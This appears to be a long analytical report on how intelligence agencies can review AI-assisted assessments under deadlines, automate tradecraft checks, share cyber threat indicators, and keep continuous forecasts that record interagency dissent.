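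In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 members of the public a set of conflicting documents of varying reliability and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. Among those with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so they were poor judges of how the chatbot had affected their work.

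### What helps a hurried reviewer

The experiment by Zhi and colleagues is also the best test of a popular remedy, having people form their own view before they see the AI's. This worked for people who had 30 minutes. Among those who had only ten, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, evidently because ten minutes was too short to read the documents and think without help.

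The alien experiment supports the same conclusion. With a timer running, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer copied 44 percent of its poor answers, compared with 59 percent for people shown it at once, but they took 14 seconds longer per case and were about as accurate. At those average speeds, someone working a 20-minute shift would get through about 22 cases answering first and 29 with the AI's answer shown at once, for total scores of about 17 and 22. An office that has to process a stream of simple detections would do worse if its reviewers answered first. Answering first may be worthwhile for a few difficult judgments, since in an exploratory analysis the participants most prone to over-reliance improved from 55 to 70 percent on hard cases when they did so. An agency can also have its specialists write down their views before a crisis begins, so that they don't have to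 spend time forming an independent view under a deadline.

Forced delay helps only if the reviewer learns something during the wait. The inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The standby order before the loss of the F/A-18 gave commanders a pause but no independent evidence about the track, and the command that ended the pause was easy to misunderstand. After that incident the Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorisation for every engagement. Hawley thought this was often too slow for ballistic missiles and effectively sidelined Patriot. An imagery office may be able to tolerate a delay of a few seconds that would disable a missile defence.

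Showing the AI's answer only on request is largely untested against a deadline, and Swaroop and colleagues list it as a question for future work. It may make people copy more of the AI's mistakes, since in their untimed sessions people who saw the AI's immediate advice on only some cases copied more of its poor answers than people who saw it on every case. The method is also impossible when the AI's output starts the review, as a machine-written warning does. An agency could then at most show the reviewer the underlying reports before the machine's conclusion.

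An AI's explanations are a weaker safeguard against its errors than they seem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that giving doctors the reasons for an AI's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice. A reviewer who is short of time may see that reasons are given and assume somebody has already checked them.

An agency can prepare reviewers before the deadline, so that the preparation takes no time when they have to decide. It can tell them the system's measured error rate, and update the figure as the system changes. This information changed the AI reviewer's behaviour in *Counting the Bandages*. The agency can also rehearse failures with reviewers. Since 2003 the Army has included incidents like the two shootdowns in Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications, although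 Hawley thought the courses were still too short. Studies of doctors cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggest that AI may help more when users have been trained in it.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases addresses the usual cause of haste. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledged that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from a pile of specimens rather than a countdown for each one, and their experiment did not vary the size of the pile. There is therefore little direct evidence for this remedy, but the figures in *Counting the Bandages* support it, since each minute of checking that the misinformed reviewer skipped led to more than six minutes of later work. More reviewers can clear a backlog of assessments within a day. They could not have given the Patriot crew another minute, but a working link to the rest of the air-defence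 network might have helped that crew identify its target.

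## Which checks can run as fast as the AI?

A reviewer who is short of time mostly checks names, formats and citations. Software can do much of that in seconds, which would let the reviewer spend those ten minutes looking for what the draft has left out. How much this helps depends on how many of the nine tradecraft standards a program can apply by itself.

Ellis promised in April 2026 that the CIA's new AI tools would compare drafts with the standards, but the remarks reported by Government Executive don't include which standards or how the agency would test the tools. The table sorts all nine standards by what a program could do.

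| Standard | What software can check in seconds | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Whether each cited report exists and the quotations match | Whether the source is telling the truth |
| 2. Uncertainty | Whether the wording follows the fixed scale | Whether the odds are right |
| 3. Facts and judgments | Whether sentences without a source carry a label such as "we judge" | Assumptions that nobody has stated |
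| 4. Alternatives | Whether the paper discusses any | Whether it has missed the important one |
| 5. Relevance | Whether the paper answers the question asked | What the reader is about to decide |
| 6. Argument | Whether the key judgments contradict the body | Whether the evidence justifies the conclusion |
| 7. Change | Whether the judgment differs from last week's | Whether the change is justified |
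| 8. Accuracy | Whether the judgment is clear enough to score later | Whether it is true |
| 9. Visuals | Whether the figures in a chart match the text | Whether the chart looks more certain than the evidence |

### Wording, sources and changes

The standard on uncertainty is the easiest to check automatically because its vocabulary is fixed. ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two sets of seven terms.

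| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A paper that mixes the two sets must include a disclaimer. Analysts also may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence describes the evidence and likelihood describes the event. A short program without AI could flag "we have high confidence that an attack is likely". It could also flag "serious possibility", the phrase that confused Kent's readers, because it is not on the scale. But it would not catch a wrong estimate, such as a draft that called an attack "unlikely" the day before it happened.

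Checking a citation takes more work. Ordinary software can confirm that the cited report exists and that the quoted words, names and figures match it. A language model or a person must then judge whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it. For example, an estimate might accurately quote a report that troops are moving towards a border, but leave out the annual exercise that explains the movement two lines later.

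Even a fallible model could save a lot of time here. Suppose a long paper makes 200 claims, four of which have no support in the cited reports, and a model catches 90 percent of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. It would flag about 13 claims, and only about a quarter of those would be unsupported. At two minutes a claim, a reviewer could check the flagged claims in 27 minutes, while checking all 200 would take almost seven hours. However, about a third of such papers would still contain an unsupported claim that nobody had examined. These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.

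Citation checks would have done little about the worst error in the 2002 Iraq estimate, because the judgment on biological weapons relied on real reports of what a source code-named Curveball had said. Under ICD 203, analysts should describe a source's access, motives and possible bias. Software can confirm that a paper contains such a description, but someone has to investigate the source to discover that he made up his story.

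Software might have helped more with the estimate's figure for chemical weapons. A program with access to the archive could have traced the number through earlier papers and shown reviewers how little evidence supported it. It could also have compared the key judgments with the more cautious main text after each edit, even in the last hour before publication.

A program can also easily find changes from earlier judgments, such as an attack called "likely" last week and "very likely" this week. It can then compare the sources listed in the two papers. If the judgment has changed but the evidence has not, the analyst must have reasoned differently and should explain how. Such a comparison would have flagged the Watch Committee's decision to drop its forecast of an offensive in Laos.

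Under ICD 203, a daily crisis report needs to mention a judgment only when it changes, so checking that reports explain changed judgments suits fast-moving events. The directive also tells analysts to avoid boilerplate explanations. A language model can easily write a plausible reason for a change, so the analyst who changed the judgment should supply the reason.

### Logic and alternatives

Software can only partly check whether an argument holds and whether another explanation fits the evidence better. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), Gerald McMahon, a US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, asks what an AI tool would have to do for its user to meet the standards on separating facts from judgments and considering alternatives. He uses the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy.

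The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A good tool would state those facts first, then say separately that such driving may be an attempt to escape surveillance. It would cite a source for that interpretation so that the analyst could decide whether it applied. If a later report showed that somebody else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion. It would also have to present any alternative explanation in the same way and explain why it was less convincing than the main one.

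An agency could test several of these requirements quickly. For example, testers could add the report about the driver and see whether the conclusion changed. McMahon also requires that judgments and alternatives be plausible, and only someone who knows the subject can tell whether they are.

AI could also do much of the work of comparing explanations. The 2016 assessment of Russian interference drew on 247 sources but did not use the formal analysis of competing hypotheses. Testing five hypotheses against each source would have required 1,235 comparisons, or about 62 hours of one analyst's time at three minutes each. The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform argues that AI can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, which would include a first pass through comparisons like these.

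Reviewers could skip most of the results, because evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help them choose. They would need to reread only the few items that favour one explanation over another. In 2016 one of these was the disputed secret report on Putin's aims. A single rating from a model would have hidden the disagreement over how to read that report.

The list of hypotheses matters more than how fast they are compared. In 1973 the CIA's analysts did not consider that Egypt might start a war it expected to lose. An AI system could suggest in seconds that a weaker army might attack for political aims, but someone has to ask it why such an army would attack and then take the answer seriously.

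### Software that comments on drafts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm that funded the Melbourne grading study, has tried to build a tool for improving analysts' arguments through its REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). According to IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), the software would point analysts to important evidence they had not considered and help them decide which explanation had the strongest support, but it would not write the report.

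The software comments on a draft, so the analyst forms a view before seeing its comments. In the experiments on people who work with AI, those who formed a view first copied fewer of the AI's mistakes but took longer. IARPA's *REASON* describes suggestions that arrive automatically and on request while the analyst writes.

According to the news site HSToday, "evidence" in the comments means information that supports or opposes a judgment, and "reasoning" means the stated justification for it. Reasoning is weak if it contains a logical flaw or fails to substantiate the judgment. A program using these definitions can criticise a paper that has plenty of sources but a poor argument, which a citation checker would pass.

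IARPA planned to fund the work for nearly four years and to have a separate team test the systems. The testers would examine whether analysts found valuable evidence, recognised strong and weak reasoning, and wrote better reports. The announcement came before any of these tests, so it is evidence of what IARPA wanted, not of what the software can do. The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, was optimistic but said there was no guarantee of success.

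A good result on those tests also wouldn't show whether the software makes analysts more accurate, because better arguments do not always lead to truer conclusions. IARPA could find out by having analysts write forecasts with and without the software's comments and scoring both sets once the outcomes are known.

IARPA cited the Curveball case to justify the programme. Software like REASON might have shown the drafters the contrary evidence again, but it could not have revealed doubts that intelligence officers had kept to themselves.

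### Testing an AI grader

A language model could also grade a whole draft, as ODNI's evaluators do. An agency could use the reliability figures from the Melbourne study to decide whether the grades are good enough. If people's errors are independent, the expected correlation between a grader and a separate panel is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

For one trained person and a panel of fifteen, this gives √(0.37 × 0.90), or about 0.57. For the average of three people, it gives √(0.63 × 0.90), or about 0.75. So if a model's grades correlated with the panel's average at 0.57, the model would be about as good as one trained reader, and at 0.75 it would be about as good as the average of three. The agency would need to test the model on reports it had never seen, whose grades the panel had already made final.

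A program may give the same paper the same grade every time and still be wrong, so running one model three times does not provide three independent readers. A checker that resembles the author, for instance because both run on the same model, may make the same errors.

A model could also reach a high correlation for poor reasons. Language models easily produce the headings and tidy layout that earned higher scores on the Melbourne scale. The Cipher Brief's article warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise. An AI grader could approve an AI writer's work on form alone.

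Checking specific facts is more promising. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer that knew the true error rate let no wrong figure through in 40 reviews, about 12 of which would have involved a draft with an error. But a reviewer that missed one error in five would still catch all 12 about 7 percent of the time. An agency would want to test such a checker on hundreds of drafts with planted errors before relying on it.

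Nobody can judge a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known, but software can at least make sure that the forecast can be scored later. ICD 203 tells analysts to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and a program can flag a forecast that lacks one of them. Mandel and Barnes had to discard vague Canadian forecasts, many of which a program could have sent back to the analysts on the day they wrote them.

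This check tempts analysts to delete a vague sentence that keeps failing, because deleting it is easier than making it precise. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but software may not detect a missing judgment.

### Agreeing on the rule instead of the message

The United States has already tried automatic review across agencies on a national scale. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to encourage companies to report signs of hacking. These signs, called cyber threat indicators, include the internet address an attacker uses and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

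The law's main rules, in the U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* (2015), require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to accept indicators in real time from anyone outside the federal government. Seven departments and offices, including the Pentagon, the Justice Department and ODNI, must then receive them automatically.

DHS may delay or alter an indicator only under controls that all seven agency heads have accepted. It must apply the controls before any agency keeps or uses the data, and they must affect every agency equally, so no agency can hold back an indicator to study it while the others wait. The officials who met to coordinate Kent's estimates argued over each sentence, but under this law the agency heads agree on the controls in advance and DHS applies them to every submission.

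DHS and DOJ's *Final Procedures Related to the Receipt of Cyber Threat Indicators* (2021) explains how the Automated Indicator Sharing system handles a submission.

1. A company or agency sends it in a standard machine-readable format over a connection it has set up with DHS.
2. Software checks the format. It rejects any part that breaks the rules and passes on the rest, except for parts that depend on a rejected one.
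3. Software looks for personal information by matching patterns and comparing entries with fixed vocabularies and known acceptable values.
4. A person reviews any part that fails these tests or may contain personal information. DHS holds that part, and anything that refers to it, but releases everything else.
5. The reviewer releases the part unchanged if it contains no personal information or if the information relates directly to the threat. Otherwise DHS removes the information and issues a new version.
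6. Software hides the submitter's identity from other agencies unless the submitter has agreed to share it.
7. DHS makes the result available to all the agencies.

The 2021 procedures do not list fields that a person must always review. DHS replaced the list of permitted fields in an earlier version of the system with general requirements. Free text probably needs human review most often, because software can match an internet address to a pattern more easily than it can interpret a note.

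Suppose a bank reports a malicious web address and adds a separate note naming the employee who clicked on it. The address goes out at once, but the note waits for a reviewer, who would probably remove the name because nobody needs it to block the attack.

The agencies also have a quick way to change the format's rules. Any member of a joint board can propose a change, and the others have two weeks to object. DHS treats silence as agreement. If someone objects, the board discusses the proposal. Disputes it can't settle go to the agency heads, who must all agree. DHS can make emergency repairs without asking the board.

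The board's rule still requires the agreement that Cline disliked, but it sets a deadline and specifies beforehand what an agency's silence will mean. One determined agency can still block a change, so the deadline speeds up only changes that no agency strongly opposes.

### What happened to the indicators

*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives yearly totals that include defensive measures, such as a technique for blocking an attack.

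| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The collection for federal agencies alone received 5.3 million items in 2024, or about ten a minute. At one minute per item, checking them all by hand would have taken more than 40 full-time staff. Automatic checks made this volume manageable because people had to look only at the exceptions.

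The totals depended heavily on a few contributors. The 2022 collapse followed the departure of a federal partner that had shared about nine million items. FedScoop reported that the partner had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that runs the system, attributed the 2024 recovery to one private company, which supplied 83 percent of the federal collection and 89 percent of the public one.

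Both of those shares come to about 4.4 million items, so the total for 2024 probably counts many of the same items twice. Without this company, the federal collection would have grown from about 525,000 items to about 900,000, much less than the tenfold rise in the table.

DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) gives another reason to doubt the older totals. It could not confirm CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020 because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and provided incomplete and contradictory documents.

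Quality was a larger problem than quantity. The eight participating organisations that the inspector general interviewed for the 2022 report said that most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. Some indicators were false alarms, including addresses that later proved harmless. The intelligence agencies' inspector general had found that much of the data did not explain why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant. A company that acts on such an indicator may block legitimate traffic.

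The system's design contributed to the lack of context because, at the time, it restricted or left optional some of the fields where a participant could have explained an indicator. A simple format is easier for software to check for personal information, but it leaves less room for explanation. The seven agencies had agreed on privacy controls, and their fast review did not check whether an indicator was correct.

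CISA later added some quality checks. It improved a list of harmless addresses that the system should not send out, and in March 2022 it introduced an opinion score, which reflects whether other sources support an indicator. Recipients can filter by score, so a hospital might block only well-supported addresses while a security company studies all of them. NORAD similarly sends its confidence along with its warning, but with CISA's score the recipient's software can act without a telephone call.

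By the 2025 report, participants mainly complained that they struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry. The inspector general asked 135 organisations for feedback. Ten that responded found the system useful, but no federal agency replied.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines the findings of the inspectors general for all seven departments and offices. They judged that agencies had generally shared indicators in good time during 2023 and 2024 and knew of no harm to anyone's privacy. But the Treasury and ODNI did not use the automated system to receive indicators, even though all the agencies had agreed on the rules.

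The Act originally ran for ten years, until 30 September 2025. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*), and Congress has since relied on short extensions. The latest runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years through the annual defence bill, arguing that AI now finds and exploits software flaws at machine speed (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with limits on past CISA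 practices that he considers a threat to free speech.

A lapse in the Act would not shut down the system, since CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to discontinue the service. But the Act protects companies from lawsuits over the indicators they share, and some would probably stop sharing without that protection. Software can pass on an indicator in seconds, but only after a company's lawyers have agreed to share it.

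### Secret evidence and a responsible official

The automated system carries only unclassified data. CISA's analysts sometimes take an indicator from a secret report and release it without the background, so recipients can block an address but may not learn why. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with companies after 2023 because it decided the likely benefits didn't justify the cost of technology and staff. Agencies exchange top-secret threat data through a separate system.

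An indicator can be useful without background, but the reviewer of an intelligence assessment needs the background. ICD 203 requires analysts to use all available sources, and no agency can confirm alone that a paper does so, because it cannot search the other agencies' files. In 2016 the State Department could have checked a draft of the Russia assessment against its own reporting in seconds, but that would not have revealed that the judgment about Putin's hopes for Trump depended mainly on one report in a CIA compartment.

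An agency could in theory give a checking program access to every compartment. A single intrusion could then expose all of them, and the program's comments might also reveal secrets. For example, a comment advising an analyst to consider contrary reporting would reveal that such reporting existed. An official at the agency that holds the secret can decide how much to reveal, and can sometimes persuade a colleague to remove a sentence without explaining why.

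McMahon argues that the analyst must remain accountable for an assessment that AI helped write, and that ODNI should revise ICD 203 to make this clear. DHS does not need an official accountable for each indicator, because a company that blocks a harmless address can unblock it. But a president who has evacuated an embassy or ordered a strike based on an assessment will want to question someone about it.

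ICD 203 also requires assessments to be independent of political considerations. Software can compare a draft with its sources, but the draft won't show whether a director privately pressed its author to change it. Analysts who suspect political pressure can complain within their own agency and then to ODNI's ombudsman, who can start an inquiry. This procedure is slow, and it depends on someone being willing to complain and on officials being willing to defend an unwelcome judgment, as the council's chair and vice chair did before Gabbard dismissed them in 2025.

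## Can agencies record agreement and dissent continuously?

Agencies can keep a running record of what their analysts expect, and they did so for ten years. Such a record quickly shows who disagrees and by how much, but not why. It can therefore replace the part of a coordination meeting that uncovers a disagreement, but not the discussion that explains it.

### The market and the reports

From 2010, analysts could use a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. In such a market, people buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. The agencies' market used points instead of money. Its prices were a continuous assessment, meaning a judgment with no publication date that people update whenever new information arrives.

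The best test of this method compared the market with 41 reports that analysts from several agencies had agreed on. The agencies published the reports between October 2012 and May 2014, and few readers doubted their quality. But the forecasts were in words, so the researchers had to convert them into numbers.

They first rewrote 99 forecast statements as questions. For 71 of these, they replaced vague wording with a test that events could settle. A warning of "widespread violence", for example, might become a question about whether, before a certain date, fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people in a single week. The other 28 questions kept the reports' looser language. The organisations that had produced the reports checked the questions before the market's administrators posted them.

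Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probability each one implied. They also gave their own forecasts before and after reading. The researchers scored these figures and the same-day market price by the average gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring the gap as the Brier score does. Always answering 50 percent would give an average error of 0.50.

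| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.302 |
| Report, as the readers understood it | 0.416 |
| Report, adjusted by the readers for later news | 0.394 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.371 |

The market had fresher information, because each report's questions were posted 13 to 237 days after its publication. But its lead was smaller on the questions with the longest delays, and it still led after the readers had allowed for later news. Neither method was well calibrated. Only eight of the 24 forecasts that readers put between 60 and 80 percent came true, as did only four of the market's 15 in that range.

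The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 83 of the questions, at least two readers gave a probability, and on 22 of these their answers differed by 0.5 or more. One reader could take a report to mean that an event was unlikely while another took it to mean the event was likely.

### Objections to the comparison

A critic who reanalysed the data in 2019 argued that the study had not really measured the reports. Each reader gave a personal forecast and then, minutes or hours later, had to set it aside and work out what the report implied, which the critic doubted anyone could do. The personal forecasts and the interpretations of the reports had a correlation of 0.52. Across the five readers, average accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.98. The best reader had a Brier score of 0.145 and the worst 0.362, so a report's apparent accuracy depended heavily on who had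 read it.

In the table, the market also did better than the readers' own forecasts, but the difference in Brier score was not statistically significant. Five analysts working alone had done about as well as the crowd. The market's traders also had advantages over the report writers. They chose which questions to answer and when to change their minds, found out whether they had been right, and were volunteers who probably liked forecasting. The critic concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out a benefit from the market.

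The objections weaken the claim that the market beat coordinated reports, but not the finding that experienced readers could take opposite meanings from the same agreed text. They arguably strengthen that finding, because readers could project their own beliefs onto a report only where its wording was ambiguous. Agencies remove most of that ambiguity when they enter a number on a fixed question.

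The study also contains evidence for keeping the written analysis. In 37 cases a reader moved away from a report's forecast after reading the report, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate. The reports' explanations of what was driving events had helped these readers even though the conclusions had not. A record of probabilities alone would lose this benefit.

The critic proposed a cleaner test, in which some analysts would answer fixed questions by their usual methods and traders in the market would answer the same questions. Some of these analysts would use the ICD 203 terms and others would use numbers, so the agencies could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the crowd.

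### Why the agencies let the market lapse

The market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Its funding ran out in 2020, and one official estimated that finished papers had cited it only 10 to 20 times in total. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked 25 national security professionals why.

One reason is that no office had the job of running the market. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it at first, then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mission of developing new methods.

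Sixty percent of the interviewees mentioned such bureaucratic obstacles, including a lack of professional incentives. Fifty-six percent said officials had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 percent said too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent blamed the difficulty of using the market, and 8 percent blamed its lack of transparency, so better software would have done little to save it.

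One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a system that would record where they had been wrong. Such fear is a serious obstacle to any standing record, since one of the main reasons to keep one is to score it later. Others complained that the forecasts did not help anyone make decisions. One saw little value in knowing whether the chance of an event was 20 or 40 percent, and another said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it.

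Samotin and colleagues also asked whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of interviewees were in favour. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality. The interviewees all knew about the market and its sister projects, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts, so support among ordinary analysts may be lower.

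The market also recorded the views of individuals, not agencies. A price of 60 cents could not show that the State Department disagreed, and no agency had to defend the figure. A record can serve the purpose of coordination only if it shows which agencies disagree and requires agencies to defend their positions.

### Documents that stay open

The agencies had already tried to keep shared text up to date with Intellipedia, a set of classified and unclassified wikis modelled on Wikipedia that began in 2005. Anyone with access could correct a page as soon as something changed. The top-secret version had 188,000 registered users by the end of 2012 (Treverton, 2016, *New Tools for Collaboration*).

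Intellipedia became a useful reference work but did not replace finished papers, and the agencies never reviewed its pages the way they reviewed those papers. In ASIS International's *Wiki and the Intel Analyst* (2008), Wertheimer, an intelligence official, acknowledged a legitimate fear that people would act on wiki text as if reviewers had checked it. Route Fifty's *Intellipedia suffers midlife crisis* (2009) quoted the view that the wiki would remain "just a marginal revolution" until agencies built it into their formal decisions. The staff of the Joint Chiefs had done so, using it to vet and publish their weekly reports.

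Analysts also had little reason to maintain the pages. Treverton surveyed 142 CIA officers and found that 74 only browsed Intellipedia. One official and colleagues from other agencies had built thorough pages, which went out of date when the group moved to new subjects. A CIA officer who blogged on the shared network described himself as "practically unpromotable". Agencies promoted people for being the recognised expert on a subject, and sharing what they knew could make them look less essential.

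Chris Rasmussen led a team at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that designed Living Intelligence. Under his plan, all the agencies would edit one page on each subject instead of writing many similar papers separately. At the time, the agencies were producing more than 50,000 analytical reports a year, and many went unread.

Management Exchange's *The Limits of Informal "2.0" Collaboration* explains that the system handled review by tagging each edit. An analyst could mark an edit as a draft, an expert approved by an agency could mark it "Review 1", and a senior official or agency representative could mark it "Review 2". The tags did not lock the page, so somebody could change it seconds later. An agency that wanted to stand behind a particular text could use a permanent link to the last version it had approved.

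This separated approval from publication, so a page could go out while reviewers were still reading it. But the published descriptions mention no stamp for rejection. Treverton described a version in which an agency's icon lit up once the agency had cleared a contribution. An unlit icon could mean that the agency objected or only that nobody there had read the page, whereas a dissent in an NIE is unmistakable.

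As of January 2016, Living Intelligence was still mostly "on the drawing boards". Rasmussen blamed the older publishing systems, which had defenders in every large organisation. If analysts had to write for the new page and also produce the usual paper, the page would only add to their work. He had not expected the software to be a problem, since it was free and most analysts could learn it.

Later proposals in the CIA's journal have gone further. *Probing Implications of Changing* attributes the resistance to the idea of a "product", whose delivery marks the end of the analysis. A 2023 article proposed that a team of five full-time and two part-time members, including a programmer and a data engineer, keep an analysis running as software. The team would give officials rough early versions, revise the work in response to their comments, and then maintain a self-updating display. Stored versions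 would show how the analysis had changed.

That plan would drop formal review because, the article argues, the delay it causes outweighs the rigour it adds. Officials can say whether an analysis answers their question, but they are poorly placed to notice that another agency has contrary evidence. The article includes a senior analyst who would play devil's advocate and check with other agencies, and it acknowledges that a team eager to please may drift towards telling officials what they want to hear.

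The 2025 plan by Grunspan and colleagues for networked teams of people and AI leaves even less room for other agencies' objections. Software would decide which teams needed each insight, so a team it passed over might never learn that there was something to dispute. In the second phase, AI would also "synthesize new data to fill gaps". A shared record would have to mark such data clearly, or agencies might agree because they took the same invented detail as evidence.

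### How well AI forecasts

People let wiki pages go stale because updating them was tedious. AI systems can now do that work, and the best of them forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best human forecasters.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI systems. In the summer 2026 round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so an agency would gain from choosing its systems carefully instead of averaging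 all of them.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with the newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute had listed the same weakness and planned a new human round for the autumn. The Metaculus result, which does not depend on old human forecasts, agrees with the institute's.

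Some doubters have changed their minds. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest. He also disclosed that he works with an AI forecasting company.

For a standing record, cost and speed matter as much as accuracy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks for one problem. An AI system can answer the same question again every hour.

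AI is weaker on conditional questions, such as how Iran would respond if the United States bombed a particular site, and officials choosing a policy often need answers to such questions. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the researchers Alexander consulted thought AI still trailed the best people. The public tests also use public information, so they do not show how well AI would weigh a secret report from a doubtful source.

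An agency could test a system on the agency's past questions, but it would have to keep the system from accessing the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on past events often leak information about the outcome. For example, a model trained on histories of the 1973 war would forecast that war very well because the histories include the outcome.

### A record that calls people together

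A simple design combines numbers that agencies can update at any time with a rule for when people must talk.

1. The agencies agree on a question, a closing date and the evidence that will settle it.
2. Each agency enters a probability and a few sentences of reasons. An AI system may propose a new figure every hour, but a named analyst is responsible for it.
3. Software subtracts the lowest figure from the highest. If the spread is above a limit, it alerts the analysts, who call one another.
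4. Officials can see the current figure throughout, with any dissent attached.

Suppose the question is whether Country A's army will enter Country B before 1 June, and the limit on the spread between estimates is 0.25. The CIA submits a probability of 0.55, the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.60 and the State Department 0.20. The spread is 0.40, so the software triggers a call. Meanwhile, officials read that the probability is 55 percent, and that the State Department puts it at 20 percent because it thinks the troops are on an annual exercise.

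The 55 percent is the median, the middle of the three figures. The average would be 45 percent, which none of the agencies believes and which hides their disagreement. The median also hides the disagreement when shown alone, so the software should always send the dissent with it.

On the call, the analysts first have to find out why they differ. They may have read the question differently, and can then fix the wording and enter new figures. One agency may have a report that the others lack. If they all have the same evidence and still disagree, the State Department's figure and reasons stay in the record. The call could take less than an hour, since the analysts discuss one question and already know each other's positions.

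The limit needs care, because random error alone will sometimes push the spread past it. Suppose three agencies really agree, but each figure contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.08. The spread would then exceed 0.25 about 7 percent of the time, and an office that checked 200 questions a day would make about 14 needless calls. With ten agencies and the same errors, nearly half of the questions would trigger a call. The limit must therefore rise with the number of agencies, or the rule must require at least two agencies to differ from the rest.

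A fixed limit also misses important disagreements about unlikely events. If one agency puts the chance of a nuclear test at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, the spread is only 0.19, but the second agency's odds (1 to 4) are about 25 times the first's (1 to 99). In the invasion example, the highest odds are six times the lowest. A second rule comparing odds would catch the disagreement about the nuclear test.

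The more dangerous gap is that the alarm responds only to disagreement. Had the record existed before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the US agencies might have entered probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 and received no alert, because they shared a false assumption about Egypt. One remedy is to add a forecast from an AI system that no agency controls and count it towards the spread. The system might share the agencies' assumption, so the office that runs the record should also randomly select some questions that have triggered no alert and ask analysts to argue against the agencies' forecasts.

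### Copying and secrets

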